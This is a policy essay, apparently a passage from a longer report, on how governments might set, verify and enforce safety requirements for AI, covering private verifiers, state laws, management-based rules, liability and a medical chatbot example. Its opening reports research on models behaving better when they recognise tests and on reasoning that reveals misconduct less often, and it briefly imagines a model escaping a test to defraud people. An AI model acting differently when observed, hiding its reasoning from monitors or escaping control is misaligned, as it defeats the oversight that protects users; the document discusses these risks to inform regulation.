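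Researchers can also alter the signals of test awareness inside a model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites 2025 work by Tim Hua and colleagues, who reduced these signals and found that the model then behaved more as it did in ordinary use. A developer could use this method to estimate how much better its model behaves when it recognises a test. But the method works only if researchers have found the right signals, and outsiders cannot use it on a commercial model unless the company gives them access.

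Reading a model's chain of thought is easier, but it is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra could do more than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, and that the reasoning it did write was less likely to reveal misconduct. OpenAI has not found Astra hiding reasoning inside ordinary text, so misconduct that is long and complicated may still leave traces in what it writes.

### Monitoring models in use

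Monitoring after release covers what people actually do with a model, and it covers far more tasks than any test. Astra had 34 serious flags in 54,218 replayed tasks, or about one in 1,600. At that rate, a test of 500 tasks would have a 73 per cent chance of finding none, while a million tasks in use would produce about 630. OpenAI monitors Astra whenever it operates other software, but warns that the monitor may miss misconduct or react after the harm is done.

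Monitors also raise false alarms. Suppose one catches 90 per cent of those 630 cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other tasks. It would find 567 real cases among about 10,600 flags, so about 95 per cent of the flags would be false. People would have to review all the flags, which takes time and means reading customers' private work.

In March 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, published a report on monitoring AI systems after release, based on input from experts in government, industry and universities. According to Gasser and colleagues, it found that testing before release had grown more sophisticated, while monitoring remained underdeveloped and received much less money and attention. The field lacked validated methods and even agreed terms. NIST distinguished six things to monitor: whether the system works, how it operates, how people interact with it, its security, its legal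 compliance and its large-scale effects. A company that monitors only security could miss a slow decline in the quality of the medical advice its system gives.

Ho and colleagues explain that 2025 guidance from the White House budget office requires American federal agencies to test high-impact AI systems under realistic conditions before using them, and to keep monitoring them afterwards. An agency can compare a system's decisions with what later happened to the people affected, but the developer of a general-purpose model often never learns what happened after somebody followed the model's advice. Even complete records of the model's conversations would therefore leave out many of the results that a regulator cares about.

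## Who sets and checks the required results for AI?

Suppose a state decides that a medical chatbot may give dangerous advice in no more than one answer in 10,000. Choosing that figure means deciding how much harm to accept in return for quick, cheap advice. This is a judgement about values, which voters normally expect their representatives to make. Checking whether the chatbot meets the figure takes technical skill.

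### Standards bodies and the "democratic deficit"

Governments that want technical detail for their AI rules have mostly turned to private standards bodies, as the EU did for its AI Act. Hadfield and Clark argue that this creates a "democratic deficit", because people who do not answer to voters make political choices.

Standards bodies began with problems on which nearly everyone wanted the same outcome. Nineteenth-century engineers agreed on the dimensions of screw threads and the quality of steel rails. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body, developed safety standards for steam boilers, which had been exploding on riverboats. Everyone wanted safer boilers, so the public lost little by leaving the details to engineers.

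People disagree about what makes hiring software fair. In 2021 ISO, the international standards organisation, published a document that sets out statistical measures of bias in AI and ways to treat it. The choice of measure can decide which applicants get interviews. Hadfield and Clark think such choices belong with regulators, judges and juries, who are ultimately accountable to the public. Most of the experts on ISO's technical committees, by contrast, work for companies that will adopt the standards.

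The public may not even be able to read the finished standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the 14 AI standards that ISO had produced by the summer of 2022, under a licence that forbade them to share the documents. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public must have free access to standards that EU law treats as a way to comply with it. Free access makes it easier for people to criticise a standard but doesn't give them a vote on it.

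Some standards leave the choice of values to the business. ISO's standard for managing AI requires a business to set its own objectives, such as fairness, and document how it pursues them. Two businesses with incompatible ideas of fairness could both comply.

### The case for private standards

In *Taking Standards Seriously* (2025), Mueller and Yoo of the University of Pennsylvania defend private standards as the best option available, though not an ideal one. An ideal regulator would be democratic, expert, quick and cheap, but these qualities conflict. For example, public consultation takes time, and the people who know most about AI often have a financial interest in it. They therefore think critics should compare standards bodies with real governments rather than with a perfect regulator.

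Mueller and Yoo argue that standards bodies do well by that comparison because their members work close to the technology, the bodies can revise a standard without new legislation, and the same standard can apply in many countries. They admit that standards do not bind anyone by themselves, that industry may capture the process, and that it may lack democratic legitimacy. They think better-designed institutions and government support can reduce these problems.

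Supporters of private standards find their best examples in computing, where such standards govern the internet and mobile networks. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's protocols, lets anyone join its mailing lists and meetings. Firms have a strong reason to follow these protocols, because a product that doesn't follow them can't connect to anyone else's. But a chatbot still works if it doesn't meet a safety standard, so its maker has much less reason to adopt the standard voluntarily.

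The European AI standards have also been slow, although a parliament would probably have taken longer to write them. Standards bodies seem well suited to deciding how to draw a sample or calculate an error rate, but the case for letting them decide how many errors the public should accept is much weaker.

### Andrea Dean's critique

Andrea Dean, of Georgetown University Law Center, objects to relying on performance measures at all. In a paper abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Dean on Performance-Based AI Governance* (2026), Dean criticises rules that permit AI systems because they are accurate, fair or robust, regardless of whether their purpose is legitimate. Dean argues that the metrics quickly lose relevance, and that such rules turn questions about values into technical ones and move power from democratic institutions to industry.

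The abstract names three case studies without giving the argument for each, but their relevance to the critique is fairly clear. The first concerns bans on police use of facial recognition. Suppose a city bans the software because it misidentifies Black people more often than white people. If a company closes that gap, the stated reason for the ban disappears. But some residents may have objected to the police being able to identify everyone at a protest, and more accurate software would make that easier.

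Dean's second case is the EU's AI Act. The critique fits the Act's requirement for "appropriate" accuracy well, but it applies to only part of the Act, which also bans some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, however accurate the system is.

Industry's influence is easiest to see in the third case, benchmarks for large language models. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out that the companies that make and sell AI also help design the evaluations. The same evaluation may serve as advertising, a proposed method of regulation, and evidence that regulation is unnecessary.

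China also has a technical test that contains a political choice. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which a chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. Developers need at least 500 test questions of each kind. These limits are much more precise than anything in the AI Act, but they do not specify which questions a chatbot should refuse, and Chinese rules also require AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

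Dean's critique is strongest when a regulator looks only at performance. A legislature can avoid this by first deciding whether to allow a use at all, then setting a required level of performance for the uses it allows. A number can also make a choice about values easier to challenge, because voters can object to a limit of one dangerous answer in 10,000 more easily than to a law that requires "acceptable" risk. Dean would prefer to base regulation on lasting principles, but somebody would still have to decide what those principles require in each case.

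### A regulatory market for hiring software

Hadfield and Clark propose a "regulatory market" in which elected governments choose the required result, and licensed private regulators work out how to achieve it and supervise the firms. Clark's employer, Anthropic, would have to buy a regulator's services if the scheme covered its models.

Hiring software is one of their examples. A state that wants such software to treat men and women alike must first decide what that means. It could require the software to select similar shares of men and women, or to give the same answer to two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. If it chose the second, it might allow different answers for at most 2 per cent of such pairs. Legislators would have to defend both the measure and the figure to voters.

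Companies then apply for licences to act as private regulators. One might inspect the data that software makers use to train their tools, while another might connect to each hiring tool and test it every night. The state grants a licence only to a company that can show its method keeps tools within the 2 per cent limit.

From a fixed date, every software maker must hire a licensed regulator. The regulator writes detailed requirements, checks whether the software maker follows them and can fine it for breaking them. Software makers can switch regulators, which gives regulators a reason to keep their fees low and their methods convenient. In theory, regulators cannot win customers by being lenient, because the state holds them all to the same limit.

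The state enforces that limit by auditing the regulators. It might send 2,000 pairs of invented applications to the tools that each regulator supervises. If the tools were exactly at the limit, about 40 pairs would receive different answers. If one regulator's tools gave different answers to 80 pairs, the state could attach conditions to its licence, suspend it or revoke it. If the state suspended or revoked the licence, the regulator's customers would have to find another regulator.

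New York's hiring law had neither a required result nor a licence that an auditor could lose. A regulatory market would also give the government fewer organisations to watch, perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. In the hiring example, the government could check five regulators with 10,000 pairs, by sending 2,000 to each regulator's customers, instead of the 2 million needed to send 2,000 to each of 1,000 software makers.

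But an average can hide bad tools. Suppose a regulator supervises 100 tools, of which 95 give different answers for 1 per cent of pairs and five do so for 20 per cent. If the state tests them all equally, the average is 1.95 per cent, so the regulator passes. Anyone who applies for a job through one of the five bad tools gets little protection. The state could apply the limit to each tool separately, but it would then need many more tests and lose much of the saving.

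The scheme could also work across borders without a treaty on what counts as fair. Each country would set its own required result and license the regulators whose methods it trusted. A company could then choose one regulator licensed in most of the countries where it sells, instead of learning a different set of technical rules for each.

### Ball's voluntary version

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) builds on Hadfield and Clark's idea but would let AI developers decide whether to take part. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which later sponsored California's bill on independent verifiers.

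In Ball's scheme, a government commission licenses several private bodies, each of which publishes its own safety and security standards. A developer that wants certification chooses one of these bodies, which audits it once a year. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's model cannot sue the developer for that harm. The developer loses this protection if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. It also stays liable for harm from its own use of its models, for example if one escapes from an internal test and defrauds people.

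Lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people, since only about half the money awarded reaches the victims. Ball compares AI developers with telephone companies, which fraud victims cannot sue merely because the fraudster used a telephone. But a developer can often train its model to refuse to help with fraud and can watch for signs of misuse, while a telephone company has much less control over what its customers say.

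Someone who lost $1 million to a fraudster using a certified model could sue only the fraudster, who might be penniless or impossible to find. One compromise Ball suggests is to limit the protection to incidents that cause less than $500 million in damage. Another is for courts to presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise. That would be fairer to victims, but Ball expects that some developers would then decline to take part.

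Ball's scheme also does less to address the democratic deficit than Hadfield and Clark's. The commission would judge whether a private body was technically competent, but that body would write the standards and so decide how much risk was acceptable. Ball thinks lawmakers could add targets later, such as a maximum number of harmful incidents, once they had better data.

### What the states have passed

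California considered giving the state a much larger role in setting AI standards than it eventually did. An early version of its bill, SB 813, might have protected certified developers in some civil cases, according to a summary in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. By July 2026 the bill proposed a seven-member state commission that would write minimum standards and more demanding voluntary ones. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes the state's Chamber of Commerce, which objected that no seven people could have enough expertise for every industry that uses AI. In August legislators removed the commission and the state-written standards. The software trade association BSA welcomed the change but still opposed the bill.

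Governor Gavin Newsom signed a reduced version of SB 813 on 9 September. Under the final text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must decide by January 2028 how to approve "independent verification organizations". Applicants will propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the law does not set a level of safety for them to verify.

California's SB 813 explicitly says that no developer has to hire a verifier, so CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* has a misleading headline. A developer that does hire one can mention the audit in a lawsuit, but the audit will not settle the case. A companion law, AB 1405, will bar unregistered auditors from auditing the controls that firms need to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

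| State law | What it does | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Creates a way to approve verifiers, whom developers may choose to hire | Signed in September; criteria due by January 2028 |
| California's AB 1405 | Requires AI auditors to register | Signed in September; registration compulsory from January 2029 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Requires the largest developers to have an independent audit every year | Signed in July |
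| Virginia's HB 797 | Orders a study of how to license verifiers | Enacted; a licensing bill may follow in early 2027 |

Of these laws, only Illinois's requires audits. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. It covers developers of the most advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million. Auditors check whether a developer has complied with the law, but the developer writes its own safety framework, as under California's SB 53, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

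Virginia's law could lead to something closer to a regulatory market. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Transparency Coalition expects legislators there to consider a licensing bill early in 2027. In July the California committee quoted a trade group's letter mentioning a proposal for verifiers in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. The pending FRONTIER Act would license verifiers at the federal level.

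### Would verifiers compete to be lenient?

New Zealand's private building certifiers showed the risk of letting developers choose who checks them. Hadfield and Clark give two more examples of inadequate oversight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were legally protected from liability for mistaken ratings. Before two 737 MAX airliners crashed, the US aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own work, and inspectors had repeatedly reported that government oversight was inadequate.

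Hadfield and Clark conclude that a regulatory market works only if the government pays for proper oversight and is willing to take licences away. They also expect private regulators to watch one another, since a regulator that exposes a lenient rival may win its customers. These replies are reasonable, but they rely on governments doing what they failed to do in both of those cases.

Ball's answer is to penalise developers who use lenient verifiers as well. If the commission revoked a lenient verifier's licence, every developer certified by that verifier would lose its protection from lawsuits, so developers would have a reason to avoid verifiers with a bad reputation. How well this works depends on how likely revocation is. If a lenient verifier saves a developer $20 million a year in safety work, and losing the protection would cost the developer $200 million, choosing that verifier still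 saves money on average unless the chance of revocation is above 10 per cent a year.

Such a severe penalty may also be hard to use. If one verifier had certified most of the large developers, revoking its licence would expose them all to lawsuits, including those that had done nothing wrong. Ball calls the penalty blunt and expects the commission to save it for serious misconduct, so a verifier that was only slightly too lenient might keep its licence. In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, customers of a bad regulator would move to another. That makes it easier for a government to revoke the regulator's licence, but gives customers less reason to worry beforehand that this might happen.

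A verifier's concern for its reputation could provide some protection against lax checking. The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors with accounting firms and notes that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, the fraudulent energy company. The collapse presumably served as a warning to other accountants, but the risk of ruin had not stopped Andersen from approving Enron's accounts.

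All this is harder because only a few companies build the most advanced models. A verifier with two customers of equal size would lose half its income if one left. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition among regulators may fail when only two or three companies make a type of AI. They suggest limiting each regulator's market share and making it easier for companies to switch regulators, and they hope a global market would support more regulators. That might work for hiring software, which many companies sell, but limits on market share would not create more developers of advanced models.

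### Who pays the verifier?

California's law lets verifiers charge the companies they assess, provided the fee is at a reasonable market rate and does not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but a company unhappy with its report can still hire another verifier the next year. If a verifier earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for another four years, an unfavourable report could cost it $8 million in future fees.

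An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who chooses and pays the auditor can help a great deal. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the limit when they were above it. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues reported in 2013 on a randomised trial that assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors in the trial wrongly reported factories as compliant about 80 per cent less often, and the factories cut their pollution. The trial made these changes together, so it doesn't show how much changing the source of payment mattered by itself.

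Anthropic proposed something similar in a framework published in June 2026, according to the California committee. The framework suggests funding evaluators with government money or a pooled fund so that they do not depend financially on any one developer. Evaluators would also be generally free to publish their concerns, except for confidential information. A pooled fund would help most if someone other than the developer also chose the evaluator.

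Verifiers can also depend on the industry through their staff. Many of the people qualified to check an advanced model have worked for a company that builds such models, and may own its shares. Ball suggests making them sell those shares, keeping recent industry employees off verifiers' boards and limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry. Strict limits would make it harder to find qualified people.

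### What if the government cannot measure the result?

A regulatory market works only if the government can tell a good private regulator from a bad one. In the hiring example, it can do that with invented applications. This is much harder in Hadfield and Clark's most detailed example, red-teaming, in which companies attack AI models to see whether the models would help somebody make a biological weapon. The required result would be "high confidence" that a model is not vulnerable to such attacks, and a panel of experts would decide what "high confidence" means.

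Suppose one red-teaming company finds 12 weaknesses in the models it tests, and another finds three. The second company may have safer customers, or it may be worse at finding weaknesses. The panel cannot tell which from the reports, and it cannot wait for a biological attack to find out. The government has then only moved the difficulty of measuring safety from the developer to the verifier.

Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need their own technical experts. They expect the panel to replace its general principle with more specific requirements as it learns. They also suggest that a government could test private regulators' methods. For example, it could give each red-teaming company the same model with ten known weaknesses hidden in it. A company that found nine would probably be better than one that found four, but even the better company might miss a kind of attack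 that the government's experts had not thought of either.

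## What could replace or strengthen rules that specify results?

A government that cannot measure whether an AI model is safe could instead require careful management, prescribe particular safeguards, make firms pay for the harm they cause, or stop important services from depending on AI. It could also keep rules that specify results but make them harder to game.

### Leashes instead of guardrails

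Coglianese, the best-known critic of performance-based regulation, still wants AI to be regulated. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue for management-based rules, which they compare to a dog's leash. Such rules leave room for exploration, but they protect the public only while someone is supervising.

They argue that regulators have to generalise. One rule can cover thousands of boilers because boilers are much alike and burst for a few well-known reasons. AI systems differ in their structure, training data and purpose, any of which can cause a fault, and developers keep changing the systems. No single design or test would therefore suit them all.

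They make an exception for narrow uses. A car with AI-assisted brakes can take the same test as any other car, because everyone agrees what brakes are for. But a chatbot can cause harm in too many ways for a regulator to list, and some of those harms are hard to define or to observe from outside.

Under Coglianese and Crum's proposal, a firm would have to write down what its system is for and how it might fail, look for weaknesses, act on what it found and keep watching for problems after release. Regulators or outside auditors could inspect the records. More dangerous products would face stricter duties. Coglianese and Crum suggest first asking what the worst outcome could be, such as lost customers for a film recommender or a person being run over by a pizza delivery robot.

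Coglianese and Crum apply this to a self-driving test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 as she crossed a road at night. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her correctly, and the human supervisor was allegedly watching television on a phone. They think that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. That is plausible, but it is easier to say in hindsight, because a reviewer before the crash would also have had rain, roadworks, cyclists and many other conditions to ask about.

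### Evidence from toxic chemicals and fruit juice

Two studies that Coglianese and Crum cite suggest that management-based rules can work. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) examined laws that 14 American states adopted in the 1990s, which required manufacturers to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. Bennear compared changes at just over 31,000 plants inside and outside those states. Plants covered by the laws reduced the total pounds of toxic chemicals they released by more than other plants did, and were more likely to change their processes to produce less waste.

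The laws required little of firms. Massachusetts requires a firm to study its use of toxic chemicals and write a plan, which a state-authorised planner must certify, but the firm does not have to follow the plan (Coglianese and Nash, 2006, *Management-Based Strategies*). Planning may have worked because managers discovered that they were wasting money on chemicals. AI developers may have less to gain from what they discover, because removing a dangerous ability from a model may lose them money.

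The extra reduction appears to have been about 30 per cent and to have faded after roughly six years, probably partly because factories found the cheap improvements in their first plans and had fewer left to find later. AI products change faster than factories, so repeated reviews might stay useful for longer, but they could also become a routine that nobody takes seriously.

Some of the recorded improvement may not have been real. In *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report to EPA on the same research project, Stavins and Miller estimate that reporting thresholds may explain up to 40 per cent of the recorded decline in Massachusetts. Suppose a plant must report its releases if it uses at least 10,000 pounds of a chemical. It uses 10,500 pounds and releases 2,000. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds, its releases might fall only to about 1,900, but the public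 record would show them falling to zero. Self-reported data can therefore make a management-based rule look better than it is, though the estimate doesn't mean that 40 per cent of Bennear's effect was false, because plants in states without planning laws had reporting thresholds too.

The other study concerns fruit juice. After an outbreak of *E. coli* from apple juice in 1996, the US Food and Drug Administration required juice makers to use hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP), the same approach that meat plants use. In *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, Minor and Parrett (2017) applied a difference-in-differences comparison to government records of food poisoning from 1998 to 2008. They estimated that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year and that its benefits compared favourably with its costs.

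But the juice rule required a specific result as well as planning. Treatment had to cut the number of dangerous bacteria by a factor of 100,000. The government's advisers had recommended combining HACCP with this "5-log reduction performance standard", according to Food Safety Magazine's *Recent FDA Juice HACCP Regulations*. The study is therefore evidence for planning combined with a performance-based rule. Buzby and Crutchfield, economists at the US Department of Agriculture, describe a separate rule, final in July 1998, that put warning labels on untreated juice. The labels came several years before juice makers had to comply with HACCP, so they probably don't explain a later fall in illness, but their effect could have grown slowly.

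Researchers could evaluate these management-based rules only because somebody was already counting pounds of chemicals and cases of illness. Stavins and Miller also describe a model in which such rules are most likely to be cost-effective when firms vary greatly and the risk is uncertain and hard to measure, conditions that describe AI well. But if nobody can measure a risk, it is hard to find out whether the planning reduced it. The evidence for management-based rules therefore comes mostly from problems that a performance-based rule could also have addressed.

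### Who decides whether the plan is any good?

A firm can comply with a management-based rule on paper without becoming safer. Coglianese and Nash describe research on British sites that had adopted formal environmental management systems. These sites kept better records and trained their workers more than similar sites, but they had no fewer accidents, and the authorities took action against them just as often.

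Most of the studies they cite found that firms with such systems polluted less. But many of these firms had adopted the systems by choice, perhaps because their managers already cared about pollution. One wood-products company introduced its system after EPA had sued it, so the lawsuit may have done more than the system to cut its pollution. Requiring the same paperwork from managers who care less might achieve much less. Bennear's study is better evidence on this point, because the plants it covered were required to plan.

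Coglianese and Crum accept that some firms will "go through the motions" and want auditors to prevent it. But an auditor has to know what a good plan looks like, and Coglianese and Lazer point out that what counts as good management is ambiguous.

Suppose two makers of medical chatbots submit their plans. One lists 40 hazards and tests each 500 times, while the other lists 400 and tests each 50 times, so both run 20,000 tests. If a listed hazard causes a bad answer once in 200 tries, the first company has a 92 per cent chance of finding it and the second has a 22 per cent chance, but the second covers ten times as many hazards. Which plan is better depends on how many hazards there are and how often each occurs, which neither the companies nor the auditor knows.

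An auditor can still catch serious failures of management. The auditor can tell from the records whether the firm ran the tests, whether anyone acted on bad results and whether the plan left out something obvious, such as driving at night. If the law requires the firm to follow its plan, the auditor can check that too. These checks protect people from a careless firm, but much less from a hazard that neither the firm nor the auditor has thought of.

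The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* of safety regulation in dangerous industries observes that management-based rules tend to operate alongside narrower rules aimed at particular sources of risk. It adds that a regulator must be able to enforce management-based rules, for example through audits and field inspections.

### Prescribing a remedy for a known hazard

When both a hazard and its remedy are well understood, a regulator can prescribe the remedy. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a user who asks a chatbot how to self-harm. A rule could require the chatbot to respond with details of a mental health crisis line. An inspector can easily check for this, and if the details are missing, it is clear who broke the rule.

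Even this rule needs careful wording. A chatbot could give the number of the crisis line and then the instructions it should have withheld, so the rule has to forbid the instructions as well as require the number. It also has to cover indirect requests, because a fixed list of trigger words would miss people who describe their intentions in other ways.

Prescriptive rules do worse when the regulator knows the harm but not all its causes. For example, if a rule bans hiring software from using race as an input, the model can still learn to discriminate by using postcodes. A developer that cannot use information about race may also find it harder to notice this discrimination.

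### Making firms pay for harm

Liability gives firms a reason to prevent harms that no official has foreseen. It requires neither a plan nor a test, so firms cannot focus on passing a test instead of preventing harm.

That reason weakens as the firm's chance of having to pay falls, as with the builder who could save money by leaving out a drainage gap. Victims of bad medical advice may not connect an illness with a conversation months earlier, and proving the connection is even harder.

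Coglianese and Crum describe the suicide of a 14-year-old girl in London. A coroner found that social media had contributed to her death, but they note that it is difficult to establish the cause in any individual case.

If a victim has to prove negligence, a judge must decide, like the auditor, whether the developer took enough care. Strict liability avoids that question because the firm pays however careful it was, but it could make the developer of a general-purpose model pay for uses it could not control.

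Liability gives companies too little incentive to prevent the largest disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it has. A company with $50 million in assets loses the same amount whether it causes $100 million or $10 billion of harm. Compulsory insurance would raise that limit, and insurers would want to inspect the firms they covered. But New Zealand's building certifiers lost their insurance when claims began to arrive, and insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on. Liability is therefore more useful for ordinary injuries whose cause a court can trace than for catastrophes.

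### AI independence

Andrea Dean criticises performance-based AI rules for turning political questions into technical ones. Dean proposes a different safeguard, "AI Independence", which the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog describes as a design constraint that keeps important systems from relying on AI.

The idea comes from elections, where experts call a voting system software-independent if a hidden fault in its software cannot change the result without leaving evidence. A machine that stores votes only in its own memory cannot meet this condition, however well it does in tests, but one that counts paper ballots can, because officials can count the paper by hand.

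Under the same principle, a hospital could let AI suggest which emergency patients to see first, as long as its nurses could do the job without it. To check, an inspector could arrive unannounced and ask the hospital to work without the AI for a few hours. The regulator would not need to know how often the AI makes mistakes.

Staff can come to depend on AI even when they officially make the decisions. If nurses at a hospital accept 98 per cent of an AI's suggestions, the AI may be very good or the nurses may have stopped checking. The hospital could find out which by slipping 50 clearly wrong suggestions into a training exercise. If the nurses caught only 20 of them, they would be relying on the AI in practice.

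Independence also costs money, because the hospital must employ and train enough people to manage without the AI. Legislators would have to decide which systems are important enough to justify the expense. It seems reasonable for a power grid or an election, but the safeguard does little to protect somebody at home who asks a chatbot about chest pain and has no nurse to check the answer.

### Measures that check one another

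A government that keeps a rule specifying results can make it harder to game by measuring more than one thing. If the rule only limits dangerous advice from a medical chatbot, the company could comply by making the chatbot refuse every question. If the regulator also limits refusals, the company could make the chatbot tell everyone to go to hospital, so the regulator would need to limit false alarms as well. Each limit blocks an easy way of meeting another, as a minimum audience would have done for Meta's housing ads.

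In Issues in Science and Technology, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco recommend keeping such measures separate, because a combined score hides the trade-offs between them. A chatbot that scores 99 for helpfulness and 61 for safety has the same average as one that scores 80 for both, but a patient should prefer the second. They also want evaluators with different incentives, so that no single interested party controls all the results.

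Extra measures also give a good product more chances to fail by bad luck. If a safe chatbot has a 5 per cent chance of failing each of five independent tests, it has a 23 per cent chance of failing at least one. Larger samples can reduce these errors but make the tests more expensive.

### Expiry dates for metrics

Gasser and colleagues propose expiry dates for evaluations, so that an evaluation would lapse unless somebody showed that it still worked. Their warning signs include sudden jumps in scores, nearly identical scores among top models, and scores that rise while real-world results do not.

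Suppose doctors review real conversations with 20 medical chatbots. In the first year, the half with the best benchmark scores gives 2 dangerous answers per 10,000, and the other half gives 10. Two years later, both halves give 6. The benchmark no longer distinguishes safer chatbots from more dangerous ones, and the regulator should replace it even if every score has gone up.

The law must also specify what happens if a metric expires before its replacement is ready. If the requirement disappears, companies will have a reason to delay the replacement. A better default would be to stop approving new products on the old metric and require doctors to review existing ones more often. Companies would then want the new metric to be ready on time.

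### Surprise tests and incident reports

Regulators can also test a product without warning after its release. An inspector could question a chatbot through ordinary accounts, choosing subjects at random from a published range and wording the questions as real users would. The company could not prepare for particular questions, and the model's input would contain fewer signs of a test.

Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. The EU's AI Act will require reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems. Coglianese and Crum suggest that AI regulators could copy American aviation, where people can anonymously report pilots who behave dangerously. The National Academies also recommend collecting data on near misses. Data on incidents and near misses may not track disasters closely enough to support an enforceable limit, but it can help a regulator see whether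 its other rules are working.

The number of incidents a company reports is hard to interpret. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of pollution-prevention plans, argues that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported pollution, depending on how well regulators can verify the reports. If a chatbot company's reported incidents rise from 20 to 60 a year, its product may have become more dangerous, or its staff may be reporting more honestly. Fining the company for each report would encourage it to report less. The regulator would do better to fine it for hiding incidents and to compare its reports with complaints from patients and hospitals.

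### Who has to prove what?

Suppose a rule allows a chatbot one dangerous answer in 10,000, and doctors who review 10,000 answers find one. The regulator cannot prove a breach, because a chatbot exactly at the limit would give at least one dangerous answer in a sample that size 63 per cent of the time. The company cannot prove compliance either, because the true rate could plausibly be nearly five times the limit. The chatbot can therefore stay on the market only if the regulator has the burden of proof.

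Putting the burden of proof on the company gives it a reason to gather better evidence, which it can usually do more cheaply than the regulator. But this also delays some safe products while their makers collect the evidence, and small companies may not be able to afford the wait.

For catastrophic risks, a strict burden of proof could amount to a ban, since no feasible test can show that a disaster will happen less than once in a million years. A legislature might want such a ban for some models. Otherwise, it has to say what weaker evidence is enough, such as a safety case that independent experts have tried and failed to refute.

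### How a weak safety rule can make a product less safe

For many AI products, a developer trains a general-purpose model and a separate company adapts it for a particular use. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show mathematically that a weak requirement that applies only to the adapting company can make the finished product less safe.

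In the simplest version of their model, safety is a single number. The developer raises it from zero, and the adapting company can then raise it further but not lower it. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two firms share. Each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so each additional unit of safety costs more than the last. The regulator can set a minimum safety level, or floor, for either firm and enforce it perfectly.

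Suppose each unit of safety brings in $100 million, which the two firms share equally, and adding *x* units costs a firm $100 million × *x*². In millions of dollars, a firm earns an extra 50*x* − 100*x*² from its own safety work, which is highest when *x* is 0.25. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25 units.

| Rule | Developer adds | Adapting company adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapting company's profit |
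|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | $18.75 million | $18.75 million |
| Floor of 0.4 for the adapting company | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | $20 million | $4 million |
| Floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the adapting company | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | $25 million | $25 million |

With no floor, the developer gains by doing some of the safety work, because the adapting company would add only 0.25 whatever the developer did. Under a floor of 0.4, the developer knows that the adapting company must reach that level even if it has to do all the work itself. By doing nothing, the developer loses $5 million in revenue but saves $6.25 million in costs, so it does nothing, and the product ends up less safe than it would have been without the rule.

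In this example, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the adapting company has the same effect. A floor of 0.5 or more does not, because it rules out any product less safe than the unregulated one. Laufer and colleagues prove that some harmful floor exists for any division of revenue that gives both firms a share.

Floors for both firms can improve safety and raise both firms' profits. The firms could not reach this outcome through a promise alone, because the adapting company moves last and a promise, unlike a floor, would not bind it. Once the developer had added 0.5, the adapting company could add only 0.25 and earn $31.25 million instead of $25 million. The developer would expect this and do less in the first place.

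Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which firms choose both safety and performance. Weak minimum safety requirements aimed mainly at the company that adapts the AI model again reduced safety, but requirements that fell about equally on both firms could leave both better off.

The model is a warning about where to place a duty and does not predict what any real law will do. It assumes that the regulator can measure safety, although measuring it is the main difficulty with AI. It also assumes that customers will pay extra for safety. If they would not, neither firm would provide any without a rule, so a floor could not reduce it. But hospitals do care about safety, and a developer could easily leave medical testing to the companies that adapt its AI model if the law made only those companies responsible.

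### A combination of rules for a medical chatbot

Suppose a company adapts a general-purpose model into a chatbot that advises a hospital's patients about their symptoms. A legislature could combine several types of rule.

| Duty | Form | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Never prescribe medicines | Prescriptive | Chatbot company |
| Give emergency or crisis-line details when a patient describes certain dangers | Prescriptive | Chatbot company |
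| Give no more than one dangerous answer in 10,000, within separate limits on missed emergencies, false alarms and refusals | Performance-based | Chatbot company |
| Meet a minimum score on medical questions before selling the model for this use | Performance-based | Model developer |
| Search for new hazards, test every update and follow a written plan | Management-based | Both firms |
| Report serious incidents and near misses | Disclosure | Both firms and the hospital |
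| Compensate injured patients and carry insurance | Liability | Chatbot company, which may recover money from the developer |
| Keep a nurses' telephone line that works without the chatbot | AI independence | Hospital |

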